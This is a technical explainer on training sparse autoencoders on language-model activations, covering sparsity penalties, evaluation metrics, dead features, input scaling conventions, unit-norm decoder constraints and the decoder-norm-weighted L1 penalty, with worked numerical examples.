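# Sparsity penalty schedules and decoder norm constraints in training sparse autoencoders

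## Sparse autoencoders and the loss they are trained on

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network with one hidden layer that learns to reproduce its input while using only a few of its hidden units at a time. In research on language models, the input is a vector of activations, the numbers the model computes at one layer while processing one token (a word or piece of a word). The SAE approximates this vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers hope many of those directions will each correspond to something a person can recognise and name.

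Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One possible cause is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. To separate these concepts, a dictionary needs more directions than the activation vector has entries. The same vector can then be written as a combination of those directions in infinitely many ways, and only requiring sparsity, meaning that few directions are used at once, narrows the choice.

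Bricken and colleagues applied the idea to a layer of 512 neurons, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. Here, a feature is one hidden unit of the SAE together with the direction it adds to the output, whether or not anyone can interpret it. One of their features responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. The neuron whose activity most closely tracks that feature's responds to a mixture of non-English languages.

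In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) have since challenged the premise in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, where they found that the neurons of a model's MLP layers (its feed-forward layers) are as sparse a basis as SAE features. Their result concerns MLP neurons, whereas many SAEs, including those on Claude 3 Sonnet, work on the residual stream, the running total of the layers' outputs. SAEs remain in use, and contributors to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) called them "a valuable tool" in June 2026.

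### The network and its loss

Let x be an activation vector with n entries, and let M be the number of features, usually many times n. The encoder and decoder are

f(x) = ReLU(W_enc (x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The encoder first subtracts a learned bias, b_dec, which serves as a centre for the data. The matrix W_enc then produces one score per feature, and the encoder bias b_enc shifts each score to give the feature's pre-activation. ReLU replaces negative pre-activations with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, which gives the feature activations f_i. The decoder multiplies each f_i by that feature's column of W_dec, written d_i, sums the products and adds b_dec back. Some versions omit the first subtraction. In principle, the encoder can still compute the same functions, because b_enc can absorb the shift.

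The standard loss of 2023 and early 2024, which Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, take as their baseline, is

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i

The first term is the squared distance between the input and its reconstruction. The sum in the second term is the L1 penalty, and the sparsity coefficient λ sets its weight. Training adjusts the matrices and biases to lower the average loss over a large set of activation vectors. Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion vectors.

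For example, an SAE for vectors with two entries might have two features, d_1 = (1, 0) and d_2 = (0, 1). Its encoder uses the same two directions, with b_dec = (0, 0), b_enc = (−0.2, −0.2) and λ = 0.1. For the input (3, 1), the pre-activations are 2.8 and 0.8. Both are positive, so both features are active and the reconstruction is (2.8, 0.8). The squared error is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08, the L1 penalty is 3.6, and the loss is 0.08 + 0.1 × 3.6 = 0.44. For the input (3, 0.1), the second pre-activation is −0.1, which ReLU sets to zero. The reconstruction is then (2.8, 0), the squared error is 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05, the L1 penalty is 2.8, and the loss is 0.05 + 0.1 × 2.8 = 0.33.

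Researchers want to keep the number of active features, known as L0, small. The loss uses L1 instead because the count provides no useful gradient. For the earlier input (3, 1), lowering the second encoder bias from −0.2 to −0.21 leaves two features active, so a penalty on the count does not change and its gradient is zero. The L1 penalty drops from 3.6 to 3.59, or by 0.001 after scaling by λ, while the squared error rises by 0.0041. Because the error rises by more than the scaled penalty falls, training on this input would move the bias back up. If a feature contributes so little to the reconstruction that shrinking it always lowers the scaled penalty by more than it raises the error, training shrinks it until it switches off.

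The substitution harms reconstruction because L1 penalizes the size of an activation as well as its presence, as Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) point out in *Jumping Ahead*. The resulting underestimation of feature activations is called shrinkage.

### How researchers measure the result

As a measure of a trained SAE, L0 means the average number of active features per input. In the toy case it is 1.5.

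Normalised squared error, also called the fraction of variance unexplained, divides the SAE's mean squared error by the error of always predicting the average activation vector x̄:

normalised squared error = E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄‖²

The reconstructions of the two toy inputs have a mean squared error of 0.065. The inputs' average is (3, 0.55), and each input lies at a squared distance of 0.2025 from it. Dividing 0.065 by 0.2025 gives a normalised error of 0.32. This is high, even though every reconstructed entry is within 0.2 of its true value, because the two inputs barely differ.

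With real activations, the measure more often overstates how good the reconstruction is. In many models, a few very large entries put most of the variance along a single direction, the first principal component. An SAE that reconstructs this direction accurately scores well even if it reconstructs everything else poorly. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on Qwen-2.5-7B that explained 99.96% of the variance overall but missed 33% of the variance outside that direction. If the direction holds a share w of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, the reported error understates the error on everything else by a factor of about 1/(1 − w). The size of this gap varies considerably. The two errors nearly agree for the 2024 Gemma Scope dictionaries, but for their successor, Gemma Scope 2, the error outside the main direction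 is about twice the reported one.

Loss recovered measures the effect on the language model itself. Researchers replace the activations with the SAE's reconstruction, let the model carry on, and record its cross-entropy loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token. With CE for that loss,

loss recovered = 1 − (CE with SAE − CE intact) / (CE with zeros − CE intact)

A perfect reconstruction scores 100%, and an SAE that always outputs zeros scores 0%. The score depends heavily on how much the zeros raise the model's loss. Suppose the intact model has a loss of 3.0 and the SAE raises it to 3.2. If zeros raise it to 10, the SAE scores 97%, but if they raise it only to 5, the same SAE scores 90%. Some groups therefore report the increase in loss itself, here 0.2, which is called delta loss. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) uses it as its main measure.

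A dead feature is one that almost never activates. While ReLU outputs zero, no gradient passes back to the feature's encoder weights, so a feature that never activates has no direct way to recover. Groups use different cut-offs for counting a feature as dead. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) use no activation for 10 million samples, and report fewer than 1% dead. Templeton and colleagues checked a sample of 10 million tokens and found about 2% dead in their dictionary of 1 million features, 35% at 4 million and 65% at 34 million. Rajamanoharan and colleagues count a feature as dead if it activates on fewer than one in 10 million tokens. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) uses a window of 5 million inputs, and a shorter window counts more rare features as dead. The SAEs in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) had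 at most 3 dead features out of 16,384 at any recorded checkpoint, with a 10-million window and an extra loss term that trains inactive features on the remaining error.

Much of the variation in the share of dead features comes from the activations. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with identical settings on different models and got almost no dead features on GPT-2 but over 70% on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures. At the start of training, a feature's pre-activation is a constant, set by how its encoder direction lines up with the average activation, plus a part that varies with the input. If the average is large compared with the variation, the pre-activations of features that point away from it never rise above zero. The ratio γ is the length of the average vector divided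 by the length of the vector of standard deviations. Over 100,000 samples, the predicted share of features that are dead under ReLU from the start is Φ(−4.26/γ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is about one in 100,000 at γ = 1 and 39% at γ = 15, which is roughly AlphaFold3's γ. The SAEs in the study also kept only the k largest activations on each input (TopK), which leaves even more features dead. Subtracting the average from the activations cut the initial share of dead features on AlphaFold3 from 98% to under 5%.

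### The frontier

Raising λ lowers L0 but makes the reconstruction worse, so a single pair of scores is of little use for judging a training method. Researchers train a series of SAEs at different values of λ and plot reconstruction quality against L0. A method's frontier is the curve of the best reconstruction it reaches at each L0, and one method beats another when it reconstructs better at the same L0.

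Anthropic published a small sweep of this kind in April 2024, with 131,072 features in every run. It used a variant of the penalty above in which each activation is multiplied by the length of its decoder column.

| Activations | λ | L0 | Normalised squared error | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer model, MLP | 2 | 99.6 | 0.031 | 98.3% |
| One-layer model, MLP | 5 | 38.7 | 0.066 | 96.4% |
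| One-layer model, MLP | 10 | 20.1 | 0.131 | 91.4% |
| Four-layer model, MLP | 2 | 264.0 | 0.068 | 96.8% |
| Four-layer model, MLP | 5 | 69.9 | 0.125 | 92.9% |
| Four-layer model, MLP | 10 | 26.5 | 0.185 | 88.4% |
| Four-layer model, residual stream | 2 | 81.6 | 0.095 | 95.7% |
| Four-layer model, residual stream | 5 | 33.2 | 0.163 | 90.4% |
| Four-layer model, residual stream | 10 | 8.7 | 0.255 | 83.9% |

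At λ = 5, the number of active features (L0) ranges from 33 to 70 depending on where the activations come from, so λ alone does not determine sparsity. Researchers also can't rank these runs by total loss, because λ is part of the loss. L0 is somewhat unstable too. Anthropic reports cases where training twice as long with half the features changed the squared error by less than 1% but cut L0 by 30%, so small gaps between frontiers should be treated with some caution. A frontier also doesn't measure whether the features are meaningful. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single metric of whether an SAE was working and found none that satisfied them.

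### Why λ depends on the scale of the inputs

Multiplying the toy inputs and biases by 10 turns the input (3, 1) into (30, 10). The squared error grows a hundredfold to 8, while the L1 penalty, before multiplying by λ, grows tenfold to 36. With λ still at 0.1, the penalty's share of the loss falls from 82% to 31%, although only the units have changed. Setting λ to 1 brings the share back to 82%. If the inputs and biases grow by a factor c, λ has to grow by c as well. For a penalty on the number of active features, λ has to grow by c², because that number does not change.

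Lieberum and colleagues note that the raw lengths of activation vectors can differ by orders of magnitude between the layers of one model. To correct for this, researchers usually multiply the whole dataset by a single constant before training. This leaves the normalised squared error of a given reconstruction unchanged, because the numerator and denominator scale by the same factor.

There are two conventions for that constant. Anthropic scales the data so that the vectors have an average length of √n, which makes a typical entry about 1 in size. This is meant to give a particular λ the same effect in models of different widths. The suggested default is λ = 5. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) uses the same scaling, although the team had by then replaced the L1 penalty with another. Templeton and colleagues instead set the average squared length to n, which is nearly equivalent, and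 identical if all the vectors have the same length.

The other convention, used in both *Jumping Ahead* and *Gemma Scope*, sets the average squared length to 1. This makes vectors shorter than under Anthropic's scaling by a factor of about √n. For Gemma 2 9B, whose residual stream has 3,584 entries, that factor is about 60, so an L1 coefficient of 5 under Anthropic's scaling corresponds to about 0.08 under this convention. *Gemma Scope* penalises the number of active latents, so its coefficients convert by a factor of 3,584. One of them, 0.0006, would be about 2 under Anthropic's scaling.

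*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) follows neither convention. Its SAE has λ = 0.01, but the penalty is the mean of 8,192 feature activations, where most others use the sum, and the inputs are centred but not rescaled. If the penalty used the sum, the equivalent coefficient would be about 0.0000012. Readers need these details to reuse a published λ.

### What the loss leaves open

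Even when the inputs are on a known scale, training can lower the L1 penalty without turning off any features, by shrinking the activations and lengthening the decoder columns to match. *Aligned Training* (2026) lists two standard ways to prevent this, holding every decoder column at length 1 or multiplying each activation in the penalty by the length of its column.

The other question is when to apply the penalty and how strongly. λ can have its full value from the first step or rise from zero over part of training, and the penalty can push all activations toward zero equally or push strong ones less.

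## Fixing every decoder column at unit length

An SAE can lower a plain L1 penalty without becoming sparser by shrinking its activations and lengthening its decoder columns to compensate. Suppose a feature has encoder weights w_i, encoder bias b_i, decoder column d_i and activation f_i. Dividing w_i and b_i by a number k > 1 divides the pre-activation by k, and the activation too, because ReLU(z/k) = ReLU(z)/k. Multiplying d_i by k then keeps the feature's contribution to the reconstruction the same, since (f_i/k)(k d_i) = f_i d_i. The pre-activation keeps its sign, so the feature is active on the same inputs and L0 doesn't change, but the feature's share of the L1 penalty falls by a factor of k.

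A feature with activation 2 and a decoder column of length 1 adds a vector of length 2 to the reconstruction and 2 to the sparsity penalty. Dividing the activation by k and multiplying the column by k leaves the vector unchanged but divides the penalty by k, so the feature adds 1 to the penalty at k = 2 and 0.02 at k = 100. Since k has no upper limit, training can bring the whole penalty arbitrarily close to zero at any L0, and the penalty no longer encourages sparsity. Rajamanoharan and colleagues give this as the reason for controlling the lengths of the columns.

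The toy SAE from the previous section had a loss of 0.44 on the input (3, 1). Dividing its encoder weights and encoder biases by 10 and lengthening both decoder columns to 10 leaves the reconstruction at (2.8, 0.8) and the squared error at 0.08. The L1 penalty falls from 3.6 to 0.36, and the loss falls to 0.116.

Ordinary training tends to lengthen the decoder columns. The L1 penalty makes the activations too small, so the reconstruction x̂ falls short of the input x, here by (0.2, 0.2). The gradient of the squared error with respect to a column is −2 f_i (x − x̂), which for the column (1, 0) is (−1.12, −1.12). A step against that gradient makes the column longer.

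### Forms of the constraint

The usual remedy is the unit-norm constraint, which requires ‖d_i‖ = 1 for every feature throughout training. Rescaling by any k other than 1 would violate the constraint. Under this constraint, the activation f_i equals the length of the vector that the feature adds to the reconstruction.

The constraint applies only to the decoder, and extending it to the encoder makes reconstruction worse. In *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, Costa and Tolooshams (2026) trained SAEs with 16,384 features on Pythia-160M, a small language model. In one version, each feature's encoder weights were identical to its unit-length decoder column, and there was no encoder bias. Letting the encoder weights vary in length but not direction cut the normalised squared error from 0.118 to 0.091 for TopK SAEs and from 0.100 to 0.087 for JumpReLU SAEs, which use a learned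 threshold. Each figure comes from a single run.

A looser rule requires only ‖d_i‖ ≤ 1. Under an L1 penalty, the best column length is still 1 for any feature that the SAE uses. For example, doubling a column of length 0.5 and halving the feature's activation leaves the reconstruction unchanged but halves the feature's penalty. A feature that contributes nothing has no such pressure toward length 1. Rajamanoharan and colleagues report a suggestion from Anthropic that is consistent with this difference, namely that the looser rule can help distinguish productive directions from unproductive ones. They expected no systematic effect on performance and kept the exact rule for simplicity.

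The constraint can also be built into the decoder's formula. The trained parameter is then a vector v_i of any length, and the decoder uses d_i = v_i/‖v_i‖. This is a special case of weight normalisation, which writes a weight vector as g v/‖v‖, with the length g fixed at 1 instead of learned. Changing the length of v_i doesn't affect the output, so the gradient with respect to v_i is always perpendicular to v_i and needs no correction. But with plain gradient descent, every perpendicular step makes v_i slightly longer, and a longer v_i turns less for a step of the same size. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) uses this form to prevent rescaling from trivially minimising the L1 penalty. Its decoder divides v_i by ‖v_i‖ or a small constant, whichever is larger, so a column can be shorter than 1 if v_i is almost zero.

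### Precedents in sparse coding

The constraint is older than SAEs. Classical sparse coding, which researchers developed partly as a model of the visual cortex, looks for a dictionary U and a separate code z for each input x that minimise

‖x − U z‖² + λ Σ |z_i|, with every column of U no longer than 1

Sparse dictionary learning, an older problem than SAE training, has no encoder. An iterative procedure finds the code for each input, then a gradient step updates the dictionary, and each column is rescaled to length 1. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026), a theoretical paper that uses this older problem to study SAEs, gives the same reason for the constraint: without it, scaling the dictionary up and the codes down by the same factor, or the reverse, leaves the reconstruction unchanged.

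In *Improved Training of Sparse Coding Variational Autoencoder via Weight Normalization*, Jiang and de la Iglesia (2021) compared training with and without the constraint in a model that uses an encoder instead of the iterative procedure. The model had 450 columns and learned from patches of natural images. Without the constraint, 296 of the columns looked like noise and their activations barely varied between images. With it, only 76 fell below the same activity threshold, and the mean squared error fell from 0.00875 to 0.00769. The noisy columns were also extremely short, so their length did not make up for their small activations and they contributed little. The size of the improvement may not carry over to SAEs, because this model's encoder outputs a probability distribution over codes, and models of this kind tend to leave units unused anyway.

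Bricken and colleagues adopted the constraint in their 2023 recipe for training SAEs on language models. They also applied it when replacing dead features, setting each new decoder column to an input that the SAE reconstructed badly, rescaled to length 1.

### One training step

A training step under the constraint has four parts. With d for a column and g for the gradient of the loss with respect to it:

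1. Compute g.
2. Remove the part of g that is parallel to the column, leaving g − (g·d)d.
3. Give the result to the optimiser, usually Adam, which updates the column.
4. Divide the column by its new length.

The dot product in the second part has to be computed separately for each column.

Suppose a decoder column is d = (0.6, 0.8) and the gradient of the loss with respect to it is g = (1, 2). Then g·d = 2.2, so the part of g parallel to d is (1.32, 1.76), and subtracting it from g leaves (−0.32, 0.24). Gradient descent moves the column in the opposite direction, so to reduce the loss at fixed length, the column turns so that its first entry grows and its second shrinks.

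With plain gradient descent, the second part would hardly matter. Costa and Tolooshams derive this by expanding the rescaled update for a small step size η. The length of d − ηg is about 1 − η(g·d), so dividing by it gives

(d − ηg) / ‖d − ηg‖ ≈ d − η(g − (g·d)d)

Rescaling alone therefore removes the parallel part, up to terms of order η². In the example with η = 0.01, the final columns with and without the second part differ by less than 0.0001 in each entry.

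Adam behaves differently because it scales the update to each entry of the column separately. It keeps a running average of each entry's gradient (the first moment) and squared gradient (the second moment), then moves the entry in proportion to the first moment divided by the square root of the second. On the first step, this ratio is the sign of the gradient, so every entry moves by η.

Take a column (0.6, 0.8) with gradient (1, 2). If the part of the gradient parallel to the column is kept, Adam lowers both entries by 0.01, to (0.59, 0.79), and rescaling gives (0.5984, 0.8012), which turns the column the wrong way. If the parallel part is removed first, the gradient is negative in the first entry and positive in the second, so Adam moves the column to (0.61, 0.79), and rescaling gives (0.6112, 0.7915), which is a turn in the right direction. The example exaggerates the problem, since the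 parallel part is more than five times as long as the rest of the gradient, but the cause is general. A large parallel part affects Adam's moment estimates for every entry, and rescaling afterwards can't undo that. It also inflates the second moments, which makes the useful part of each step smaller.

Under an L1 penalty, the parallel part does not average to zero over training. Once the encoder reaches the best scale for a feature, the average of g·d is exactly −λ times the feature's average activation, because at that scale a slight increase in the activations would reduce the squared error by as much as it raised the scaled penalty. The perpendicular part averages zero once the column reaches its best direction. Late in training, Adam's first moment would therefore accumulate mostly a constant pull towards longer columns, which the constraint forbids. TopK SAEs have no L1 penalty, so their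 parallel part also averages zero once the scale has settled.

Bricken and colleagues give a shorter explanation in their appendix. They first tried only resetting the columns to length 1 after each step, but this discarded any change in length and so made the gradient Adam used differ from the true one. Removing the part of the gradient parallel to each column beforehand gave a "small but real reduction in total loss". They give no figure for the reduction, and they describe the evidence for their training choices in general as anecdotal, without rigorous ablations. They put this change last in a list ordered roughly by importance.

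The final rescaling is still necessary. Even a perpendicular step makes a column slightly longer, as the hypotenuse of a right triangle is longer than either leg. Costa and Tolooshams note that this drift adds up over long runs. Adam's division by the second moments can also bring back some movement along the column. In the example, the column's length after the Adam step was 0.998.

A smaller mismatch remains even with both corrections. The first moment averages gradients from earlier steps, and each of those was perpendicular to the column's direction at that step, not its current one. *Training nGPT* (2026), which applies the same projection to unit-length weight vectors in a language model, notes that a full treatment would also carry the first moment over to the vector's new position. Rajamanoharan and colleagues avoided the mismatch by setting β₁ = 0, which turns off gradient averaging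 and which they found slightly better in general.

### Overlap between columns

Fixing the lengths can also affect the angles between columns. Costa and Tolooshams analysed two features that are active on the same input, in an SAE whose encoder weights equal its decoder columns and which has no biases. Let ρ be the cosine of the angle between the columns. If both columns have length 1, a small gradient step on the squared error moves ρ towards zero, unless the two features contribute identical vectors. If the lengths n_1 and n_2 are free and ρ is positive, this movement is guaranteed only when n_1² + n_2² > 2/(1 + ρ). At ρ = 0.5 the threshold is 1.33. The squared lengths of two columns of length 1 sum to 2, which is enough, but those of two columns of length 0.7 sum to only 0.98.

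This pressure is much weaker in standard SAEs, where the encoder has its own weights. When Costa and Tolooshams gave the encoder separate weights, features that were often and strongly active together tended to keep decoder columns with a positive overlap, even though every column still had length 1. These features were not confused with each other because each one's encoder direction responded little to the other's decoder column.

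### Weight penalties on unit-length columns

The constraint changes the effect of other terms in the loss. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, penalized the SAE's encoder and decoder weights to see whether runs with different random seeds would learn more similar features. They tested an L2 penalty (the sum of squared weights) and an L1 penalty (the sum of their absolute values).

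With unit-length columns, the decoder's share of the L2 penalty is constant, because the squares in each column sum to 1 and the total is the number of features. Its gradient with respect to each column is parallel to that column, and the second part of the training step removes it. The L2 penalty therefore acts only on the encoder. An L1 penalty on the weights still affects the decoder, because a column of length 1 has a smaller sum of absolute values when it has fewer nonzero entries.

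The first experiments used MNIST, a set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. Jedryszek and Crook trained SAEs with 1,568 features and an L1 penalty on the activations, using three random seeds per setting. They counted a feature as shared between two runs if it had the same match in the other run by encoder weights and by decoder columns, with a cosine similarity above 0.7 in both cases. They called a feature alive if the cosine similarity between its encoder weights and decoder column was above 0.1, whereas the usual definition is based on how often a feature activates.

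| Initialisation and decoder | Weight penalty | Features with a decoder match above 0.7 | Alive features shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untied, unconstrained | None | 3.57% | 0.00% |
| Untied, unconstrained | L1 | 4.66% | 0.60% |
| Untied, unconstrained | L2 | 7.38% | 2.90% |
| Tied, unit-norm | None | 48.28% | 1.74% |
| Tied, unit-norm | L1 | 51.62% | 14.10% |
| Tied, unit-norm | L2 | 42.88% | 22.50% |

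"Tied" here means the encoder weights and decoder columns start equal and can then diverge. The paper's text gives 1.9% where its table has 1.74%. In the constrained setting, L2 raised the share of alive features found in both runs about thirteenfold, but the looser measure, a decoder match above 0.7, fell slightly.

The results don't isolate the effect of the unit-norm constraint, because the tied initialization and the constraint always changed together. The unconstrained runs without a weight penalty could also shrink activations and lengthen decoder columns to compensate, so their activation penalty may have been weaker in practice. An L2 penalty on both matrices partly prevents this rescaling, because it grows with column length.

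All the language-model runs used the constraint and the tied start. Jedryszek and Crook compared features across seeds for TopK SAEs with 16,384 features on layer 3 of Pythia-70M, with k set to 40, 80, 150 or 320. The L2 penalty raised the shared fraction of alive features from under 2% to about 35%, but most features died. At k = 40, only 1,699 were alive with the penalty, compared with all 16,384 without it. The number of shared features therefore rose from at most about 330 to about 590, a much smaller relative gain than the rise in the shared fraction. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary, but they did not train a small SAE without the penalty to check.

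They also tested steering by adding 5 d_i to the model's activations while it generated text. Because the columns have unit length, every feature gets a push of the same size. The success rate rose from 6.3% without the L2 penalty to 13.0% with it, but only among features for which an automated method had produced a usable explanation. All 300 sampled features had a usable explanation without the penalty, but only 185 of 300 did with it. If the rest count as failures, the rate with the penalty is 8%.

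### Recipes from 2025 and 2026

Many recent recipes still use the constraint. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) normalises the columns after every iteration and removes the gradient component parallel to each column to suit its optimiser, a variant of Adam. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (Beattie, Stevens and colleagues, 2025) does both for ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on image models. *PhysSAE* (2026), which studies neural networks trained to solve physical equations, rescales the columns after each Adam update. According to Jedryszek and Crook, the constraint is also a default in SAEBench, a widely used benchmark for SAEs.

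Some of these recipes do not use an L1 penalty. Beattie and colleagues keep both steps for TopK SAEs. Costa and Tolooshams use the constraint for TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs, and for Matryoshka SAEs, which learn several nested dictionaries at once. A penalty on the number of active features does not change under rescaling, so the original argument does not apply to it. In the practical notes in *Training SAEs*, Stevens gives one remaining reason for the constraint, which is that unit-length columns make activations comparable between features. This affects which features are active in a TopK SAE, because it keeps only the k largest activations. If the columns have equal lengths, these are also the k largest contributions to the reconstruction. Without the constraint, a feature with large encoder weights and a short column could be among the k while contributing little.

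When comparability is the only goal, researchers can normalise the columns after training instead. For a ReLU SAE, dividing each column by its length and multiplying the feature's encoder weights and bias by that length leaves every reconstruction unchanged. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) normalise the columns after training and compare features between runs by the angles between their columns.

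*Aligned Training* drops the unit-length constraint, on the grounds that normalising the columns requires careful synchronisation with Adam. It weights the sparsity penalty by column length instead.

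## Multiplying the penalty by the decoder norm

In April 2024, Anthropic dropped the unit-norm constraint and changed the penalty instead. The decoder columns can take any length, and the penalty multiplies each activation by the length of its column:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i ‖d_i‖

Let u_i = f_i ‖d_i‖, the length of the vector that feature i adds to the reconstruction. The sum of u_i over all features is the total length of these vectors. Rajamanoharan and colleagues call this sum the reparameterisation-invariant L1 penalty, or RI-L1. A more descriptive name is the norm-weighted L1 penalty.

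"Invariant" refers to the rescaling that defeats the plain L1 penalty. Dividing an activation by k and multiplying its column by k gives

(f_i / k) ‖k d_i‖ = (f_i / k) k ‖d_i‖ = f_i ‖d_i‖

for every k > 0. The reconstruction doesn't change either, so the whole loss stays the same. The rescaling that cut the toy SAE's loss from 0.44 to 0.116 in the previous section therefore no longer helps. With columns of length 10, the shrunken activations 0.28 and 0.08 each count ten times, the penalty is 3.6 as before, and the loss stays at 0.44. The same argument covers any penalty that depends on the activations only through u_i.

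### Converting to unit-length columns

Free column lengths make raw activations hard to compare. An activation of 4 on a column of length 0.5 adds a vector of length 2, and so does an activation of 1 on a column of length 2. Anthropic therefore treats u_i as the feature's activation. To simplify its analysis code, it applies the conversion mentioned in the previous section, which gives a trained SAE unit-length columns:

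w_i′ = ‖d_i‖ w_i, b_i′ = ‖d_i‖ b_i, d_i′ = d_i / ‖d_i‖

The decoder bias stays the same. Each new pre-activation is ‖d_i‖ times the old one, so the new activation is u_i. For example, a feature with column (0.3, 0.4) and activation 4 becomes one with column (0.6, 0.8) and activation 2. Both add (1.2, 1.6) to the reconstruction. The formulas fail only for a feature whose column has length zero, and such a feature contributes nothing.

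Skipping the conversion can distort experiments that add a feature's decoder column to a model's activations. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) warns that a coefficient of 1 may not be an equal intervention in two different dictionaries, and recommends recording decoder norms in any comparison.

### Is it equivalent to the constraint?

The two methods have the same solutions, but training takes different routes to them.

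Any SAE with free column lengths can be converted to a unit-norm SAE with the same reconstructions. The converted SAE's plain L1 penalty, Σ u_i, equals the original's norm-weighted penalty. Every unit-norm SAE is also a special case of an SAE with free lengths, and for it the two penalties are equal. The two objectives therefore have the same minimum value, reached with the same contributions u_i and column directions. The only difference is that each unit-norm solution corresponds to a family of free-length solutions, one for every choice of column lengths. Local minima correspond in the same way as long as no column has length zero, because small changes to one SAE match small changes to its converted version.

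This lets us compare total losses under the decoder norm constraint with those under the norm-weighted penalty when λ and the data are the same, though total losses at different λ are still not comparable.

The argument needs three conditions:

- The activation function must scale with its input, as ReLU does. With a learned threshold, the threshold has to be rescaled too.
- The encoder weights must be free to change separately from the decoder. If they always equal the columns, lengthening a column also raises the activation.
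- No other term in the loss can depend on the lengths of the weights. The L2 weight penalty that Jedryszek and Crook tested would break the equivalence, as would weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at each step. Anthropic's recipe has no weight decay.

### How the gradients differ

Let r = x − x̂ be the reconstruction error vector, and let e_i = d_i/‖d_i‖ be the direction of column i. For an input that activates feature i, the gradients are as follows.

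| Gradient of the loss | Unit-norm columns, plain L1 | Free columns, norm-weighted L1 |
|---|---|---|
| With respect to the activation f_i | λ − 2 r·e_i | ‖d_i‖ (λ − 2 r·e_i) |
| With respect to the column, along e_i | removed by the constraint | f_i (λ − 2 r·e_i) |
| With respect to the column, perpendicular to e_i | −2 f_i × (perpendicular part of r) | −2 f_i × (perpendicular part of r) |

The middle row contains a new gradient that affects the column's length. The gradient of λ f_i ‖d_i‖ with respect to d_i is λ f_i e_i, which points along the column, so gradient descent on the penalty shortens the column. The size of this gradient is λ f_i whatever the column's current length. The squared error usually has the opposite effect. In the toy SAE with unit-length columns, the squared error alone gives the first column a gradient of (−1.12, −1.12). The penalty adds 0.1 × 2.8 × (1, 0) = (0.28,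 0), for a total of (−0.84, −1.12). Training still lengthens this column, but by less.

For a single input, the effects of the reconstruction error and the penalty cancel when r·e_i = λ/2, which is 0.05 in the toy case. The reconstruction still falls short of the input along the decoder column at that point, so shrinkage persists under the new penalty. Anthropic lists it as an area for improvement.

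The cancellation also removes the constant pull towards longer columns that Adam caused in the previous section. The norm-weighted penalty pulls equally in the opposite direction, so the two pulls average to zero once a feature's scale has settled. Adam can use the full gradient, and the columns don't need rescaling after each step.

The encoder's gradient is ‖d_i‖ times what it would be for the converted SAE. For example, if the toy SAE's first activation increases from 2.8 to 28 and its column shortens from 1 to 0.1, its contribution stays at 2.8. The gradient with respect to the activation changes from −0.3 to −0.03, and the gradient with respect to the column's length changes from −0.84 to −8.4. For the same contribution, a shorter column therefore slows learning in the encoder and speeds it up in the decoder, at least under plain gradient descent.

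Since the loss is the same for every column length in a family of solutions, the starting point and the optimiser determine which lengths training reaches. Under plain gradient descent with very small steps, the starting point fixes one quantity for good. The loss doesn't change when d_i grows by a small percentage and w_i and b_i shrink by the same percentage, so the gradients must satisfy

d_i · ∂loss/∂d_i = w_i · ∂loss/∂w_i + b_i ∂loss/∂b_i

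The left side sets how fast ‖d_i‖² changes, and the right side sets how fast ‖w_i‖² + b_i² changes, so the difference between these two quantities stays constant. If the encoder weights start equal to the decoder column and the bias starts at zero, the difference starts at zero, and the two quantities stay equal as they grow or shrink. Adam scales each entry's update separately, so in practice the difference is only roughly constant.

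### Starting with short columns

Anthropic starts the decoder columns in random directions with a fixed length between 0.05 and 1, and suggests 0.1 for most cases. The encoder weights start equal to the decoder columns, and all biases start at zero.

If the common starting length is c, an active feature has activation c (e_i·x) and column length c, so

u_i = c² (e_i·x)

At c = 0.1, the penalty is 100 times smaller than at c = 1. With Anthropic's scaling of the inputs, e_i·x roughly follows a standard normal distribution over random directions, and its positive part averages 0.4. So for 131,072 features, the sum in the penalty starts at about 52,000 when c = 1 and at about 520 when c = 0.1.

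It would be wrong to conclude that reconstruction has a 100-fold head start over sparsity. Every contribution to the reconstruction is also 100 times smaller, and the balance within each feature's gradient is still λ against 2 r·e_i. What changes is the error r. About half of the features are active at the start, and their contributions add up to approximately

x̂ ≈ (c² M / 2n) x

where M is the number of features and n the number of entries in the input. Take M = 131,072 and n = 512. With c = 1, the first reconstructions are about 128 times as long as the inputs, so the first gradients mostly reduce this enormous overshoot. With c = 0.1, they are about 1.3 times as long.

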